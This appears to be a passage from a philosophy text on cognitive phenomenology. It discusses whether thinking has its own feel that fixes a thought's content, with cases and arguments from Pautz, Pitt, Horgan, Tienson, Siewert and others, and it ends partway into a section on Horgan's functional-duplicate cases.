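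Critics such as Eric Lormand and Joseph Levine reply that sensory phenomenology can explain all these differences. A war report may bring images of ruined houses and a feeling of dread, while a bedtime story brings neither. "Visiting relatives" may bring to mind a crowded spare room on one reading and a long drive on the other. Pautz points out that someone who knew no English would hear English speech divided up differently than an English speaker would, and might also feel stressed at not understanding.

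Elijah Chudnoff tried to avoid this reply with an array of dots that one first sees as just dots, and then as part of a proof of a mathematical theorem. For example, a square of dots can be divided into one dot in the corner, three around it, five around those, and so on, which shows that the first few odd numbers add up to a square number. The dots haven't changed, but they now seem to mean something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that inner speech might still explain the difference, since a person following a proof is likely to be talking it through. In the odd-number example, the person also sees the dots in L-shaped groups, and visual grouping is sensory.

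Some cases seem to involve no words or pictures. A friend asks Siewert, "Did you bring the book?" and after a moment's puzzlement he realises which book she means. He says that such realisations needn't involve any imagery. Others who have looked for the same experience report much less. Alvin Goldman uses the tip-of-the-tongue experience, in which one knows what one wants to say but can't find the sound of the word. Lormand answers that this is a sensory experience of a gap, like hearing silence, together with a feeling of effort. That seems incomplete, because a person searching for "sextant" will immediately reject "compass", and a gap plus effort would feel much the same whatever the missing word was. But the rejection could result from an unconscious process, so the example doesn't show that the search for "sextant" has a feel of its own.

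Even if some of these cases succeed, they involve large differences in content. Wars and bedtime stories differ in many ways that could affect a reader's experience, whereas the two shapes differ only in their number of sides. If experience fixes the content of all our thoughts, then even thoughts that differ this little must feel different.

### One thought, two experiences

Wilson tested whether his experience could change while the content of his thought stayed the same. He thought that George Bush was President, with sights and sounds in mind from a speech he had seen on CNN. He then doodled, wandered around the room and had the same thought again, this time with no experience that was distinctly about Bush. He admits that he may have been mistaken about his experience, or even about which thought he was having. He also recommends trying this with a class of students, whose reports vary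 widely.

Horgan and Tienson could say that the CNN pictures merely accompanied the first thought, and that the feel of the thought itself was the same both times. One person's failure to notice a feeling is fairly weak evidence that it wasn't there. But Horgan and Tienson say you "cannot miss" the phenomenology of a thought's content if you pay attention. Because Wilson paid attention and didn't notice it, his report is more of a problem for them than for someone who expects the feeling to be hard to detect.

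How much the example matters also depends on how a thought's feel relates to its content. Pitt and Mendelovici have defended an *identity view*, on which having a thought with a certain content just is having an experience with a certain phenomenal character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a *grounding view* to Farkas and White, among others. On this view, a thought has its content in virtue of its phenomenal character, but the two are distinct.

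A grounding view requires only that each phenomenal character determine a single content. Two different characters can still ground the same content. The encyclopedia's example is that two phenomenal properties might both ground the representation of one exact shade of red. But one character can't ground two different contents, so if thoughts about chiliagons and thoughts about megagons have the same character, a grounding view can't give them different contents. An identity view needs a one-to-one match between characters and contents, because one content can't be identical with two different characters.

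| What we might find | Possible example | Grounding view | Identity view |
|---|---|---|---|
| One content, two characters | Wilson's two thoughts about Bush | Allowed | Ruled out |
| One character, two contents | "That's a megagon", meaning a thousand sides or a million | Ruled out | Ruled out |

An identity theorist can reply that the contents in Wilson's example weren't quite the same. Pautz notes that on this view, two people who say "Aristotle was smart" and have slightly different cognitive experiences are thinking slightly different narrow contents, though both are thinking about Aristotle. This reply answers the example, but it means people may rarely have exactly the same thought.

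The second row is a problem for anyone who thinks a thought's feel alone fixes its content. Pitt lists three theses that he shares with Siewert, Horgan and Tienson: conscious thought has its own kind of phenomenology, different thoughts have different phenomenologies of this kind, and thoughts with the same phenomenology have the same content. The pair of shapes threatens the last two. Pitt supports those two mainly with an argument about how we know our own thoughts, rather than with contrast cases.

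Neither view can easily explain a conscious thought with no phenomenal character. Wilson suspects that we have such thoughts, perhaps because consciousness can process only so much information at a time. He says he only sometimes has Strawson's "understanding-experience". Defenders could treat these thoughts like standing beliefs and say that their content is derived.

### Must feel and content vary together?

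Bailey and Richards think that a function from characters to contents isn't enough. Suppose everyone who has experience P perceives something as red, but people can also perceive things as red without P. They argue that it is then hard to see why P's particular nature should make the perception about red. They mention experiments in which Paul Bach-y-Rita gave blind people a kind of vision by connecting a camera to a device that stimulated their backs. Horgan and Tienson haven't ruled out that these people had the same visual contents as sighted people through very different experiences. Bailey and Richards conclude that the theory needs *covariation*, so that feel and content never vary independently.

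This demand seems too strong. A tomato is coloured because it is red, even though a lemon is coloured without being red. Similarly, two thoughts could have the same content because of different feels. But Bailey and Richards are right that we need an explanation of why a particular feel gives rise to a particular content. For the tomato, the explanation is obvious, since being red is a way of being coloured. Nobody has offered a similar explanation for the feel of thinking about a chiliagon.

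Even if feel and content always varied together, the content could explain the feel just as well as the reverse. *Representationalists* such as Fred Dretske and Michael Tye think it does. Horgan and Tienson would then need a separate argument that the feel explains the content. *Phenomenology and Perceptual Content* tries to supply one for perception, using ideas from Edmund Husserl. It identifies the content of a perception with what it would take to bring the object more completely into view, and traces this back to visual and other sensations. This could work for the back of a chair, which you can see by walking around it. It is less clear how to extend this to a thought about what would have happened if someone else had won an election.

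### Can feelings combine like words?

Bailey and Richards have a more direct argument about thoughts. Suppose the relevant feel is sensory. I might believe that dinner will be meatloaf while picturing a plate of meatloaf, the singer Meat Loaf, or my grandmother, who is famous for her meatloaf. Someone else could picture the same plate while thinking that soy-loaf is a healthy alternative. Beliefs and images therefore don't correspond one to one. Horgan and Tienson agree that images don't fix content, which is why they appeal to a non-sensory feel.

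If each thought has its own simple, non-sensory feel, there must be a great many of these feels, because after the thousand-sided figure comes one with a thousand and one sides, and so on without end. Bailey and Richards think it implausible that a finite mind could produce a new simple feel for every possible thought. People form new sentences by combining familiar words, so perhaps the feel of a thought is similarly made up of the feels of its concepts. The feel of thinking about a thousand and one sides would then combine the feels of "thousand", "and", "one" and "side".

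Bailey and Richards doubt that feels combine in the right way, because the same ingredients can occur in thoughts with different truth conditions. Their examples are:

- Undetached rabbit parts have tail subsets.
- There are subsets, there are rabbit tails, and there are undetached rabbit parts.

Even if "subset" and "undetached" each have their own special feel, a thinker could have both feels whether saying that the parts have the subsets or merely listing the parts and subsets. Something else has to distinguish the two.

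A defender can answer that the ingredients of an experience are often arranged, not just combined. A red disc above a green square looks different from a green disc above a red square, though the colours and shapes are the same. But a visual arrangement is spatial, and having a subset is not a spatial relation. It is hard to say what a non-sensory arrangement of feels would be, except that it matches the structure of the thought. Bailey and Richards take this as a reason to think that the feel gets its structure from the content, which would make the content prior to the feel.

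### Thinking as a thin experience

Loar, David Bourget and Mendelovici all accept that intentionality comes from phenomenal character, but they think that thoughts have too little phenomenal character to account for everything we seem to think. They disagree about where the rest of the content comes from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Loar holds that much of a thought's content depends on its "lateral connections" with other mental states, and that the whole network ultimately gets its content from states with phenomenal intentionality. The concept of a chiliagon might be connected with "side", which is connected with seeing edges, and with "thousand", which is connected with counting. Two thoughts that feel alike can then differ in content because their connections differ. Bourget also thinks that thoughts derive their contents from phenomenal intentional states,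 but in several ways.

Wilson questions whether Loar has described a single kind of content. On Loar's account, some concepts get their content from perception, and others, such as "and", get it from their role in reasoning. Wilson asks what the phenomenology of "and" could be, and why content that comes from a role should count as phenomenal. Loar could reply that such content is derived, and that only its source needs to be phenomenal. That works for "side" and "edge", but the phenomenal source is less obvious for "and", whose role in reasoning seems enough to fix its content.

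Mendelovici's answer is more radical. She holds that intentionality simply is phenomenal consciousness, so thoughts have the rich contents we normally ascribe to them only in a derived sense that isn't genuine intentionality. Her *Immediate and Reflective Senses* distinguishes what we are immediately aware of when we have a thought from what we understand about its apparent object when we reflect. Applied to the two shapes, this might mean that you and the woman are immediately aware of much the same thing, perhaps a shape with very many sides, and that you think of the exact number only when you reflect on what a "megagon" is. This fits what many people notice when they use a technical term without going through its definition.

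None of these philosophers can defend the determinacy argument in the form that Graham, Horgan and Tienson gave it. If the connections between thoughts distinguish a thousand sides from a million, as Loar thinks, then functional facts explain much of the determinacy that cognitive phenomenology was supposed to explain. If nothing in the thought itself distinguishes them, as Mendelovici's view suggests, then the determinacy premise is false of many thoughts, at least in the strict sense of "content". How worrying that would be depends on how much derived content can explain instead. A thin experience doesn't make someone worse at geometry if they reliably say that a megagon has a million sides and reason correctly about it.

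### Charlie's clock

Suppose that thinking has a feel of its own, and that this feel is as fine-grained as anyone could want. Pautz argues that it still wouldn't fix what we think. His argument relies on what he calls *sensory-functional conditions*, which include a person's perceptions, mental images, inner speech and experiences of acting, together with dispositions to have more of them. The non-sensory feel of a thought is supposed to be distinct from all of these. Colour experiences are likewise distinct from sound experiences, and someone could have any series of colour experiences with any series of sound experiences. Pautz argues that it should therefore be possible to combine the feel of any thought with any sensory-functional conditions.

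Charlie has the feel that supposedly makes someone believe there is a picture on the wall behind them. But the sentence that runs through Charlie's mind is "There is a clock on the wall", and Charlie understands it just as we do. If Charlie forms an image, it is of a clock. If someone asks for the time, Charlie turns around and looks at the wall. Pautz thinks Charlie obviously doesn't believe there is a picture there. Horgan and Tienson seem committed to saying Charlie does, because they write that any creature with this feel has the belief "even if its overall phenomenology is otherwise quite different from your own".

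The baby who has an adult's feeling of thinking that two plus two equals four is another case of this kind. In one place, Horgan and Tienson seem to also require the thinker to have a "sufficiently rich network" of other experiences. Pautz replies that Charlie and the baby both have plenty of other experiences.

Nemo is a more extreme case. He has a long series of the non-sensory feels that we have when we think, but he has never had any sensory experiences, mental images or inner speech, and has never even seemed to act. If those feels are enough for thought, Nemo believes that two plus two equals four and that there is a picture on the wall behind him. Pautz says that we can rule this out without any investigation, since Nemo has never had any experience of walls, pictures, counting or one thing being behind another.

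Pautz also uses Nemo's situation to argue that cognitive phenomenology does not exist. If we had it every day, we should be able to imagine having it and no other experience, just as we can imagine hearing and having no other experience. When Pautz tries, he imagines seeing black and saying to himself that nothing much is happening, both of which are sensory. This is weaker evidence, because people usually imagine an experience by forming a sensory image of it, and that alone might make a non-sensory experience hard to imagine.

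In the last case, Elmer sees a rabbit and says, "There's a rabbit." In a second scenario, the feel of thinking about rabbits and the feel of thinking about undetached rabbit parts are swapped throughout his life, but everything sensory and functional is the same. Horgan and Tienson must say that Elmer now thinks about a rabbit part whenever he says "rabbit". Pautz finds this absurd, because Elmer still attends to the whole animal and insists that he is thinking about the rabbit and not just a part of it. By the same reasoning, Pautz adds, someone with Elmer's behaviour and sensory life could believe there was a spaceship in front of him whenever he saw a rabbit, and nobody could tell.

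| | Feel of thinking | Sensory life and dispositions | What the theory seems to imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie | Picture | Suited to a clock | Believes there is a picture |
| The baby | Two plus two equals four | A baby's | Briefly believes the sum |
| Nemo | All of ours | None | Has many of our beliefs |
| Elmer, after the swap | Undetached rabbit part | Suited to a rabbit | Believes there is a rabbit part |

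### Why the feel might not come loose

Siewert's *holist* answer to the baby case is that such feels never occur in isolation. A defender could extend this answer to Charlie, Elmer and Nemo. Since a belief requires suitable dispositions and the feel guarantees the belief, the feel must require those dispositions too.

Pautz again asks for an explanation. Horgan and Tienson can't say that the feel just is a functional property, so they would have to fall back on the comparison with electric charge and accept a necessary connection between distinct things. Pautz adds that such connections would have to be vague as well as unexplained. If the feel of thinking about a picture guarantees a tendency to imagine a picture, it isn't clear how strong the tendency must be, or what else the thinker must be disposed to do. Pautz objects to such vagueness in the most basic facts about what is possible.

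A defender might say that the connections aren't basic, because having the feel consists in believing the content, and beliefs require certain abilities. Pautz replies that this only moves the question to why believing, understood in this way, should require those abilities.

Pautz's claim that distinct properties can always occur without each other isn't true of everything we experience. A sound's pitch is distinct from its loudness, yet nobody could hear a pitch with no loudness. Perhaps the feel of a thought similarly needs *some* sensory experience. That would rule out Nemo, but not Charlie. We can hear any pitch at many volumes, so the comparison gives no reason to think that the feel of "picture" needs pictures in particular.

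One could also accept that all these cases are possible but deny that the feel fixes an ordinary content. Perhaps Charlie shares with us some more basic content that we can't express with words like "picture". Siewert speaks of the part of what we think that phenomenal character fully determines. Pautz objects that if nobody can even roughly say what these contents are, we have no reason to believe in them. They also wouldn't help with the determinacy argument, which is about whether we think of rabbits or rabbit parts, and whether we mean plus or quus.

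Siewert sometimes makes a weaker claim, that anyone whose experience matched his over a whole lifetime, including the experiences he is disposed to have, would have many of the same thoughts. The four cases don't contradict this, because each changes either the feel or the sensory life that goes with it. But as Pautz points out, such a person would also share all of Siewert's sensory experiences and inner speech, and those might fix the thoughts. So one could accept Siewert's claim without believing in cognitive phenomenology.

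The verdict on Elmer is less secure than the verdict on Charlie. A picture and a clock call for different behaviour, so Charlie's behaviour is good evidence against a belief about a picture. But Quine argued that talk and behaviour fit rabbits and undetached rabbit parts equally well once an interpreter makes suitable adjustments elsewhere, and an interpreter could reinterpret Elmer's insistence that he means the whole rabbit. Anyone who already accepts the insufficiency premise will therefore expect Elmer's sensory life and dispositions to leave the content of his thought undetermined, and will see nothing absurd in the idea that the thought's feel determines it.

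This suggests a more modest theory, on which sensory and functional facts narrow down what someone could be thinking and the feel of the thought determines which of the remaining candidates it is. The theory would avoid the problems with Charlie, the baby and Nemo, because their sensory lives and abilities would rule out the problematic beliefs. Experience would also have less to settle in the case of the two shapes, since you and the woman would give different answers if someone asked how many sides a megagon has. But the feel would still have to distinguish thoughts about rabbits from thoughts about undetached rabbit parts, and thoughts about plus from thoughts about a function that differs from it only for numbers too large to compute, and these are the cases where we have the least reason to think that anyone can feel a difference.

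## Knowing at once what you are thinking

You are waiting for a bus beside a field, and it occurs to you that rabbits have tails. A moment earlier you were thinking that the bus was late, and your hands have been cold throughout. You don't have to work out that the one about rabbits is a thought and not a sensation like the cold, that it differs from the thought about the bus, or that it is the thought that rabbits have tails. David Pitt argues that you could know these things so directly only if thinking had a feel of its own. His argument starts from this ability and doesn't depend on contrast cases, such as hearing "Visiting relatives can be boring" in two ways.

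### From three abilities to a feel

In *The Phenomenology of Cognition* (2004), Pitt uses "Immediately" (with a capital) to mean consciously, by introspection and without inference. People can normally do three things Immediately with a conscious thought, and Pitt draws a conclusion from each about how the thought feels.

| What you can do | What Pitt concludes about the feel | Pitt's term |
|---|---|---|
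| Tell the thought from the cold in your hands | It belongs only to thinking | Proprietary |
| Tell it from the thought about the bus | It differs from the feel of every other type of thought | Distinctive |
| Identify it as the thought that rabbits have tails | It constitutes the thought's content | Individuative |

In brief, the argument is:

1. People can Immediately identify their conscious thoughts.
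2. They couldn't do so "unless each type of conscious thought had a proprietary, distinctive, individuative phenomenology".
3. So each type of conscious thought has such a phenomenology.

Pitt doesn't claim that people are never wrong about their thoughts, or that they notice all of them. If his argument works, it fills a large gap in the case for the experience premise by giving a reason to believe that the way a thought feels can constitute its content.

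The hardest step is from "distinctive" to "individuative". Even if every thought has its own feel, the feel might only be a sign of the content. Pitt explains the difference using Fred Dretske's account of seeing. You can see that an apple is rotten because it looks brown, provided it wouldn't look brown unless it were rotten, even though being brown isn't the same as being rotten. You could know a thought's content from its feel in the same way.

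Pitt answers that in introspection there is no difference between how things appear and how they are. A green apple can look brown in odd lighting, but an after-image that looks orange is orange. So if you know by introspection that a conscious state has a property, you must know it because the state appears to have it. The content of your thought must therefore appear to you, and Pitt holds that only phenomenal properties can appear in consciousness.

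But plenty of things are true of an experience without being part of how it feels. A headache may be an hour old and caused by dehydration, though you can't feel either fact. Pitt's principle is plausible for how an experience feels, but it covers a thought's content only if that content is part of how the thought feels, which is what the argument is supposed to prove. Someone who often gets headaches might even learn to recognise at once the ones caused by dehydration. A defender could reply that nobody could *learn* which feel goes with which thought, since you would already have to know what you were thinking. That is a good reply to the view that we learn the connection, but the brain might have a built-in way of making it.

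### Having an experience and knowing that you have it

In the 2024 book, Pitt separates two kinds of knowledge that the word "acquaintance" can cover, using the example of *shirako*, a Japanese dish of fish milt. Pitt calls simply experiencing its taste *acquaintance-knowledge* of the taste. You could have this without knowing what you were eating, or even having a concept of shirako. If you also form the belief that this is what shirako tastes like, and base it on the taste, you have *knowledge by acquaintance*, which is knowledge of a fact and requires concepts.

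Jackson's Mary, who has never seen red, gains acquaintance-knowledge of it as soon as she sees it, even if she comes out into a room of coloured patches and can't tell which is red. On Pitt's view, she has this knowledge only while she is seeing or imagining the colour. When she stops, she keeps the ability to know what red looks like, but this is no more knowing "than the capacity to dance is dancing". Most people would say that Mary still knows what red looks like when she is thinking about something else, so Pitt uses "know" unusually strictly.

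At the bus stop, you have acquaintance-knowledge of your thought's content simply because you are consciously thinking it. If you then believe that you are thinking that rabbits have tails, your experience of the thought justifies that belief. An act of recognition comes between the experience and the belief. Pitt says this act involves neither concepts nor inference, like recognising a familiar smell before you can name it.

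This account of self-knowledge led Pitt to a stronger theory of content. In 2004, Pitt held that a thought's feel makes it express a *proposition*, an abstract object outside the mind. But introspection can't reveal an object outside the mind, or a thought's relation to one. Pitt concluded that if introspection reveals what we think, the proposition must itself be a type of experience, and thinking it is having an experience of that type (the identity view).

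Gottlob Frege warned against treating the subject matter of logic as psychological. He argued that if thoughts were private experiences, no two people could think the same thing, and logic would describe how people reason instead of how they should. Pitt replies that two people can share a *type* of experience, as they do when they both hear middle C. Facts about how thoughts happen to follow one another in somebody's head needn't be facts about the types, just as individual cats and dogs fight but the two species, considered as types, don't. This explains how two people can think the same thing, but it leaves open why one type of experience should logically imply another, when nobody would say that one smell implies another.

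### Knowing without a special feel

Pitt describes the argument as an inference to the *only* explanation of an ability we have. One workable alternative would therefore defeat its second premise, so much of the discussion in the book is an attempt to eliminate the alternatives.

Joseph Levine explains how you know what you are thinking by using the idea of *mentalese*, an inner code in which the brain does its thinking. He distinguishes two kinds of self-knowledge. You have *implicit* knowledge of what you are thinking just by thinking it "with understanding", which on this view means having the right mentalese sentence in use. You have *explicit* knowledge when a reliable process produces a second sentence whose content is that you are thinking the first. Neither kind requires the content to have a feel. You may seem to be aware of your thoughts "as it were, magically", because you receive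 the results of the process but can't observe it.

Pitt objects that reliable self-monitoring leads to a regress. Suppose a monitor in your brain causes you to believe that you are thinking about rabbits. If this belief is unconscious, it can't give you conscious knowledge. If it is conscious, you must know its content, which would require a further belief, and so on. To stop the regress, some state must "wear its content on its conscious sleeve", and Pitt sees no way for a state to do so except by having a feel.

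The regress begins only if you must know a belief's content before the belief can give you knowledge, and in general you don't have to. You can know that the bus is late without having any opinion about your belief that it is late. Levine's implicit knowledge also needs no further belief. Pitt replies that if a mentalese sentence gets its content from relations to other things, you can't know its content merely by having it in your head, just as you can't learn what a sentence means merely by writing it out. But someone who copies out a sentence of Hungarian may have no idea how to use it, whereas the brain uses its mentalese sentences in reasoning and action. The insufficiency premise was about whether that kind of use could be enough for determinate content.

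Pitt has a better objection to the claim that beliefs about our own minds simply arise, which is that we often survey what is in our minds first. You can turn your attention from a tune that has been in your head all day to the ringing in your ears, and then to the thought that you are condemned to be free, and decide which to report. It would be odd if the sound of a dinner bell contributed nothing to your knowledge that you were hearing one. Pitt thinks the same is true of thoughts, and that what you recognise in a thought must be something in consciousness.

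This makes it likely that conscious experience helps, but inner speech may be all the experience you need. Pitt says inner speech isn't enough, since you can run through a sentence in your head without understanding it. That shows the words don't constitute the thought, but they could still be a good guide to it in a person who does understand them, as brown is a guide to rot. Levine similarly suggests that we distinguish our thoughts by features of sentences in mentalese, and that these features go along with the thoughts' contents but aren't identical to them. Pitt finds it implausible that such sentences feel like anything and adds that we couldn't learn from such features what the contents *are*.

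Alex Byrne's alternative begins with Gareth Evans's observation that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the state of the world, not the state of your mind. Byrne turns this into a rule, which Pitt quotes: "If p, believe that you believe that p." Byrne points out that you can follow the rule only when you have recognised that p, and that recognising something involves believing it. So whenever you follow the rule, the belief you end up with is true, even though the fact that it is raining in Oslo, for example, is no evidence that you believe it is. The corresponding rule for working out what Fred believes would be hopeless.

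Pitt thinks this account is circular. To have a reason to apply the rule, you must know that you have recognised that p, and then you already know that you believe it. If the process is automatic, some mechanism must still respond to your *recognising* that p, and so to your mind rather than the world. Pitt allows that the mechanism's response may not count as knowledge, but still calls the account circular because the system already contains the information about what you believe. This standard seems too strict. Any explanation of how people know they are hungry will start from a bodily state that carries the information that they need food, and we don't consider such explanations circular.

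Pitt's other objection is stronger. At the bus stop you may be entertaining the idea that rabbits have tails without taking a view on whether they do. You can learn what to believe about rabbits by looking at the world, but you can't discover in this way that you are having a thought about them. The rule "If p, believe that you are thinking that p" would apply in exactly the same circumstances as the rule for belief, so something about your own mind would have to determine which one you used. Byrne's rule is therefore a better explanation of how we know our considered opinions than of how we know our passing thoughts.

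Peter Carruthers, whose account Pautz lists among those that don't require cognitive phenomenology, denies that we have direct access to our thoughts. On his view, we interpret ourselves much as we interpret other people, using our behaviour and circumstances, but also inner speech and mental images that only we can observe. This interpretation is fast and unconscious, so we seem to know our thoughts directly.

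The interpretive account rejects the premise that people identify their thoughts without inference, which Pitt thinks is very hard to deny. It would be strange to ask what evidence you have that you are thinking about rabbits. But introspection can show only that you made no *conscious* inference. You also seem to understand a remark in your own language immediately, although your brain must first do a lot of processing on the sound. The account has more trouble with thoughts that seem to arrive without words or pictures, since these give people little to interpret.

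### The same content twice

Tyler Burge has a simpler explanation of why we are so reliable. According to Pitt, Burge says that the thought "I am thinking that p" contains the thought that p, and so makes itself true. This is his answer to a puzzle about wide content. If your thought is about water partly because of the chemistry of your surroundings, it seems you would need to do some chemistry to find out what you were thinking.

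Let c be the content of your thought. When you think "I am thinking that c", you think c in doing so, which makes the self-ascription true. On Earth, both the thought and the self-ascription concern water, and on Twin Earth both concern the different liquid found there. They match in either place, even if the thinker knows no chemistry.

This reasoning doesn't require c to be determinate. Suppose there is no fact about whether the concept you express with "rabbit" applies to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts. When you ascribe the thought to yourself, you use the same concept again, so any interpretation has to give it the same content both times.

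| Interpretation of your concept | Your thought | Your self-ascription | Is the self-ascription true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | Rabbits have tails | I am thinking that rabbits have tails | Yes |
| Undetached rabbit part | Undetached rabbit parts belong to animals with tails | I am thinking that undetached rabbit parts belong to animals with tails | Yes |

The self-ascription would be false if your thought were about rabbits while your report of it was about their parts, but this can't happen because the self-ascription contains the thought. So the self-ascription is true on both interpretations, even if there is no fact about which is right. Vague words work the same way. "Everyone who is bald is bald" is true wherever one draws the line. Likewise, "I am thinking that two plus two equals four" is true whether "plus" in your thoughts means plus or quus-N.

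People who say "I know which I mean" are therefore right that they can't get such a self-ascription wrong, but this isn't evidence that their thoughts are determinate. On George's reading, Quine said much the same about the sentence "My word 'rabbit' refers to rabbits", which is trivially true for anyone who speaks the language.

Paul Boghossian thinks that containment explains too little. "I just now thought that rabbits have tails" doesn't contain the earlier thought and can be false, so containment doesn't explain why we are usually right about such things. Nor does it explain how we tell thoughts apart by their contents. These are fair objections to containment as a full theory of self-knowledge, but neither ability requires determinate contents. If your concept hasn't changed since the earlier thought, any interpretation must treat the memory and that thought alike, and the memory is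 accurate in both rows of the table. On either interpretation, you can also tell the thought about rabbits from the thought about the bus, because rabbit parts aren't buses or bus parts. An interpretation that gives different thoughts different contents preserves all the distinctions you can draw.

Pitt can answer that a guaranteed match isn't knowledge. In the 2004 paper, he distinguishes knowing that you are thinking a certain thought from knowing "which thought this thought is", and claims that we have the second kind of knowledge. Someone who knows no Hungarian could write "The following sentence is on this page" and then copy a Hungarian sentence. The English sentence is bound to be true, but the writer doesn't know what the Hungarian one means.

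At the bus stop, unlike the copyist, you can draw a rabbit with a tail, infer that a tailless animal isn't a typical rabbit, and explain your thought to a child. Someone who can do all this knows, in the ordinary sense, which thought they are having. But as Quine argued, these abilities fit both rows of the table equally well, and Pitt needs a sense of "knowing which" that rules one out.

That makes the argument's first premise much stronger. You can know which row is right only if there is a fact about it, so the premise already includes the determinacy premise for conscious thoughts. Someone who doubts that our thoughts are so determinate will not grant it. In the weaker, everyday sense, the first premise is hard to doubt, but then the second premise loses its support, because containment, memory and the ability to use a thought can explain how we know what we are thinking. So the argument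 gives no independent support to the determinacy premise. It has more force against people who accept that premise and agree that they can know by introspection which of the two contents they have in mind, because they still have to explain how.

### Does acquaintance need a feel?

Even these people can resist Pitt's conclusion. Pitt explains self-knowledge by direct acquaintance, but as Pautz pointed out in the case of plus, we can be acquainted with things other than feelings. Perhaps we are directly acquainted with our conscious thoughts and their content, although the thoughts have no phenomenal character.

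Pitt rules this out with what the book calls the *Phenomenality Principle*, that a state cannot be conscious without phenomenal properties, just as a physical object cannot lack a shape. Pitt admits that this is an "unargued but very strong intuition", but does offer some support for it in the 2004 paper. Sensations, perceptions and emotions all feel like something when they are conscious, so Pitt argues that anyone who makes an exception for thoughts should explain why they are different. But these examples are all sensory or emotional, and the two sides disagree about whether thinking is like them.

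The principle also doesn't require a *special* feel of thinking, since a conscious thought could satisfy it by coming with inner speech, as Pitt acknowledges. The Brains Blog's *Thought and Cognitive Phenomenology* tries to rule this out with another principle, that a thought is conscious only if its content is "in some manner consciously occurrent". The post considers whether inner speech could meet this condition, or whether an unconscious content could meet it by causing sensory experiences, and describes the prospects as very bleak. Hearing a sentence in your head doesn't by itself make its meaning conscious, but a critic can say that a content is conscious when it is available for reasoning, report and deliberate action. Pitt finds it hard to see how you could consciously use a thought in these ways without being conscious of its content in some further sense, though people who don't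 notice any such further awareness will find it easier.

Sam Coleman's review of Pitt's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (2024) opens by comparing the book to a whirlwind that sweeps away "dilapidated doctrines" and leaves something leaner and more elegant. The theory is economical, since experience supplies the contents of thoughts, our knowledge of those contents and the propositions themselves. But this economy also means that much of the theory fails if the principle is false. If a thought can be conscious without a feel of its own, Pitt loses both the explanation of self-knowledge and the main reason for identifying contents with experiences.

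Pautz also describes a case in which cognitive phenomenology seems unnecessary. A person has none, but is exactly like you in body, behaviour and sensory experience. This person sees a tomato while hungry, and the words "That's a round tomato" and "Food would be good" run through their head. Without any conscious inference, they then say that they believe there is a tomato there and want some food. They understand what they are saying, and it is no accident that it is true. The reports also fit the person's inner speech and what they experience themselves doing, so they do not come out of the blue.

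If Pitt is right, this person can't have the direct knowledge of their own thoughts that you have of yours. Pautz sees no reason to deny that the person has it, and for ordinary purposes there seems to be none. Pitt could reply that they only produce correct reports, without being conscious of what they think, but the person would reject that description as firmly as you would. Pautz's objection requires only that they have thoughts and know about them in the same direct way as you, not that their thoughts are as determinate as yours.

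## The duplicate who also insists: is determinacy a fact or an illusion?

Someone with no special feel of thinking could still see a tomato, want food and say so. Pautz extends this case to a whole human population that shares all our physical, functional and sensory states. Its members lack only the non-sensory feel of thinking and wanting, if we have such a thing.

This population has its own Elmer. While out hunting, he says "Lo, a rabbit" and imagines having it for dinner. Like the Elmer with the swapped feels, he insists that he is thinking about rabbits and not their parts.

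On Graham, Horgan and Tienson's view, only cognitive phenomenology makes our thoughts as determinate as they are. They can allow that this Elmer has thoughts, but there should be no fact about whether those thoughts are about rabbits or rabbit parts. The population also includes duplicates of Horgan and Graham, who write the same papers and say, like the originals, that it "is just obvious" that thoughts generally have determinate contents. On the originals' theory, the duplicates are wrong. Pautz concludes that, by Horgan and Graham's own standards, introspection is highly fallible about this question.

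Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The duplicates insist that their thoughts are determinate just as firmly as we do, so something we share with them must be enough to produce the insistence, whether or not anyone's thoughts are determinate. Our insistence alone therefore seems to be weak evidence that our thoughts are determinate.

Kriegel asked Pautz whether the laws of nature would allow such a population. Pautz needs only the weaker claim that it is possible in the broadest sense, and argues that both sides should accept this. If nobody has cognitive phenomenology, we are such a population. If we do have it, it is distinct from everything sensory and functional, so it should be possible for people to lack it. Fürst (2019), in *On the Conceivability of a Cognitive Phenomenology Zombie*, points out that defenders disagree about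 this last step. Some hold only that the feel of thinking is not reducible to sensory experience, while others hold that it could also vary independently of sensory experience. A defender of the first view could say that our sensory and functional states guarantee the feel of thinking, but would then need to explain how.

### What we have and they lack

A defender's best reply is that our evidence is the experience behind our insistence, not the insistence itself. A zombie with a broken leg would say "I'm in pain" as sincerely as you would, but this gives you no reason to doubt that you are in pain, because your evidence is the pain itself, which the zombie lacks. Similarly, if Pitt is right that we are directly acquainted with the contents of our thoughts, we have evidence our duplicates lack, even though they say all the same things.

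Pautz can't easily reject this reply, because he seems to need it himself. He thinks that a community of zombies, who have no experiences, would have massively indeterminate beliefs, if they had any. But zombies who resembled us as closely as possible would presumably also insist that they meant rabbits.

| | Sensory experience | Feel of thinking | Insists on meaning rabbits | Determinate, according to Graham, Horgan and Tienson? | Determinate, according to Pautz? |
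|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Us | Yes | Yes, if it exists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elmer's population | Yes | No | Yes | Much less than us | As much as us |
| Zombies | No | No | Yes | No | No |

If Elmer's insistence discredits ours, so does the zombies', and then Pautz can't rely on our conviction either. He would have to answer that we have experiences and the zombies don't, which is the defender's reply with sensory experience in place of cognitive phenomenology. So the duplicates show that our evidence about whether our thoughts are determinate has to be something other than what we are inclined to say. They don't show that our thoughts are indeterminate, or even that we have no good evidence about them.

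The feel of thinking is less clearly such evidence than the feel of pain is. As with plus, it is evidence only if excluding the rival content is part of what the experience is like, and a Quinean will deny that it is.

It is also much easier to say what the zombie lacks than what Elmer's population lacks. Pautz imagines hearing a friend say, "Let's go to the bar later," then picturing the local bar and asking what time. He tries to imagine the same episode with all its sounds, images, feelings and dispositions but without the feel of thinking, and finds that he can't. Yet he can easily imagine his life without any sounds. Galen Strawson suggested to him that without the feel of thinking he would just be very bored. Pautz doubts this, since he would have the same feelings and dispositions. In any case, boredom is a single change, whereas removing the feel of every thought should change his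 experience in many ways.

Pautz's failure could be due to a limited imagination. But if the feeling of thinking is what makes us sure that we mean rabbits, we might expect to have a better idea of what it would be like to lose that feeling.

### A man who seems to speak Chinese

Horgan uses similar cases to argue for the opposite conclusion. In *From Agentive Phenomenology to Cognitive Phenomenology* (2012), he describes people who have normal sensory phenomenology and are functional duplicates of a normal human being, but differ from one mentally. He thinks considering these cases helps readers recognise their own cognitive phenomenology.

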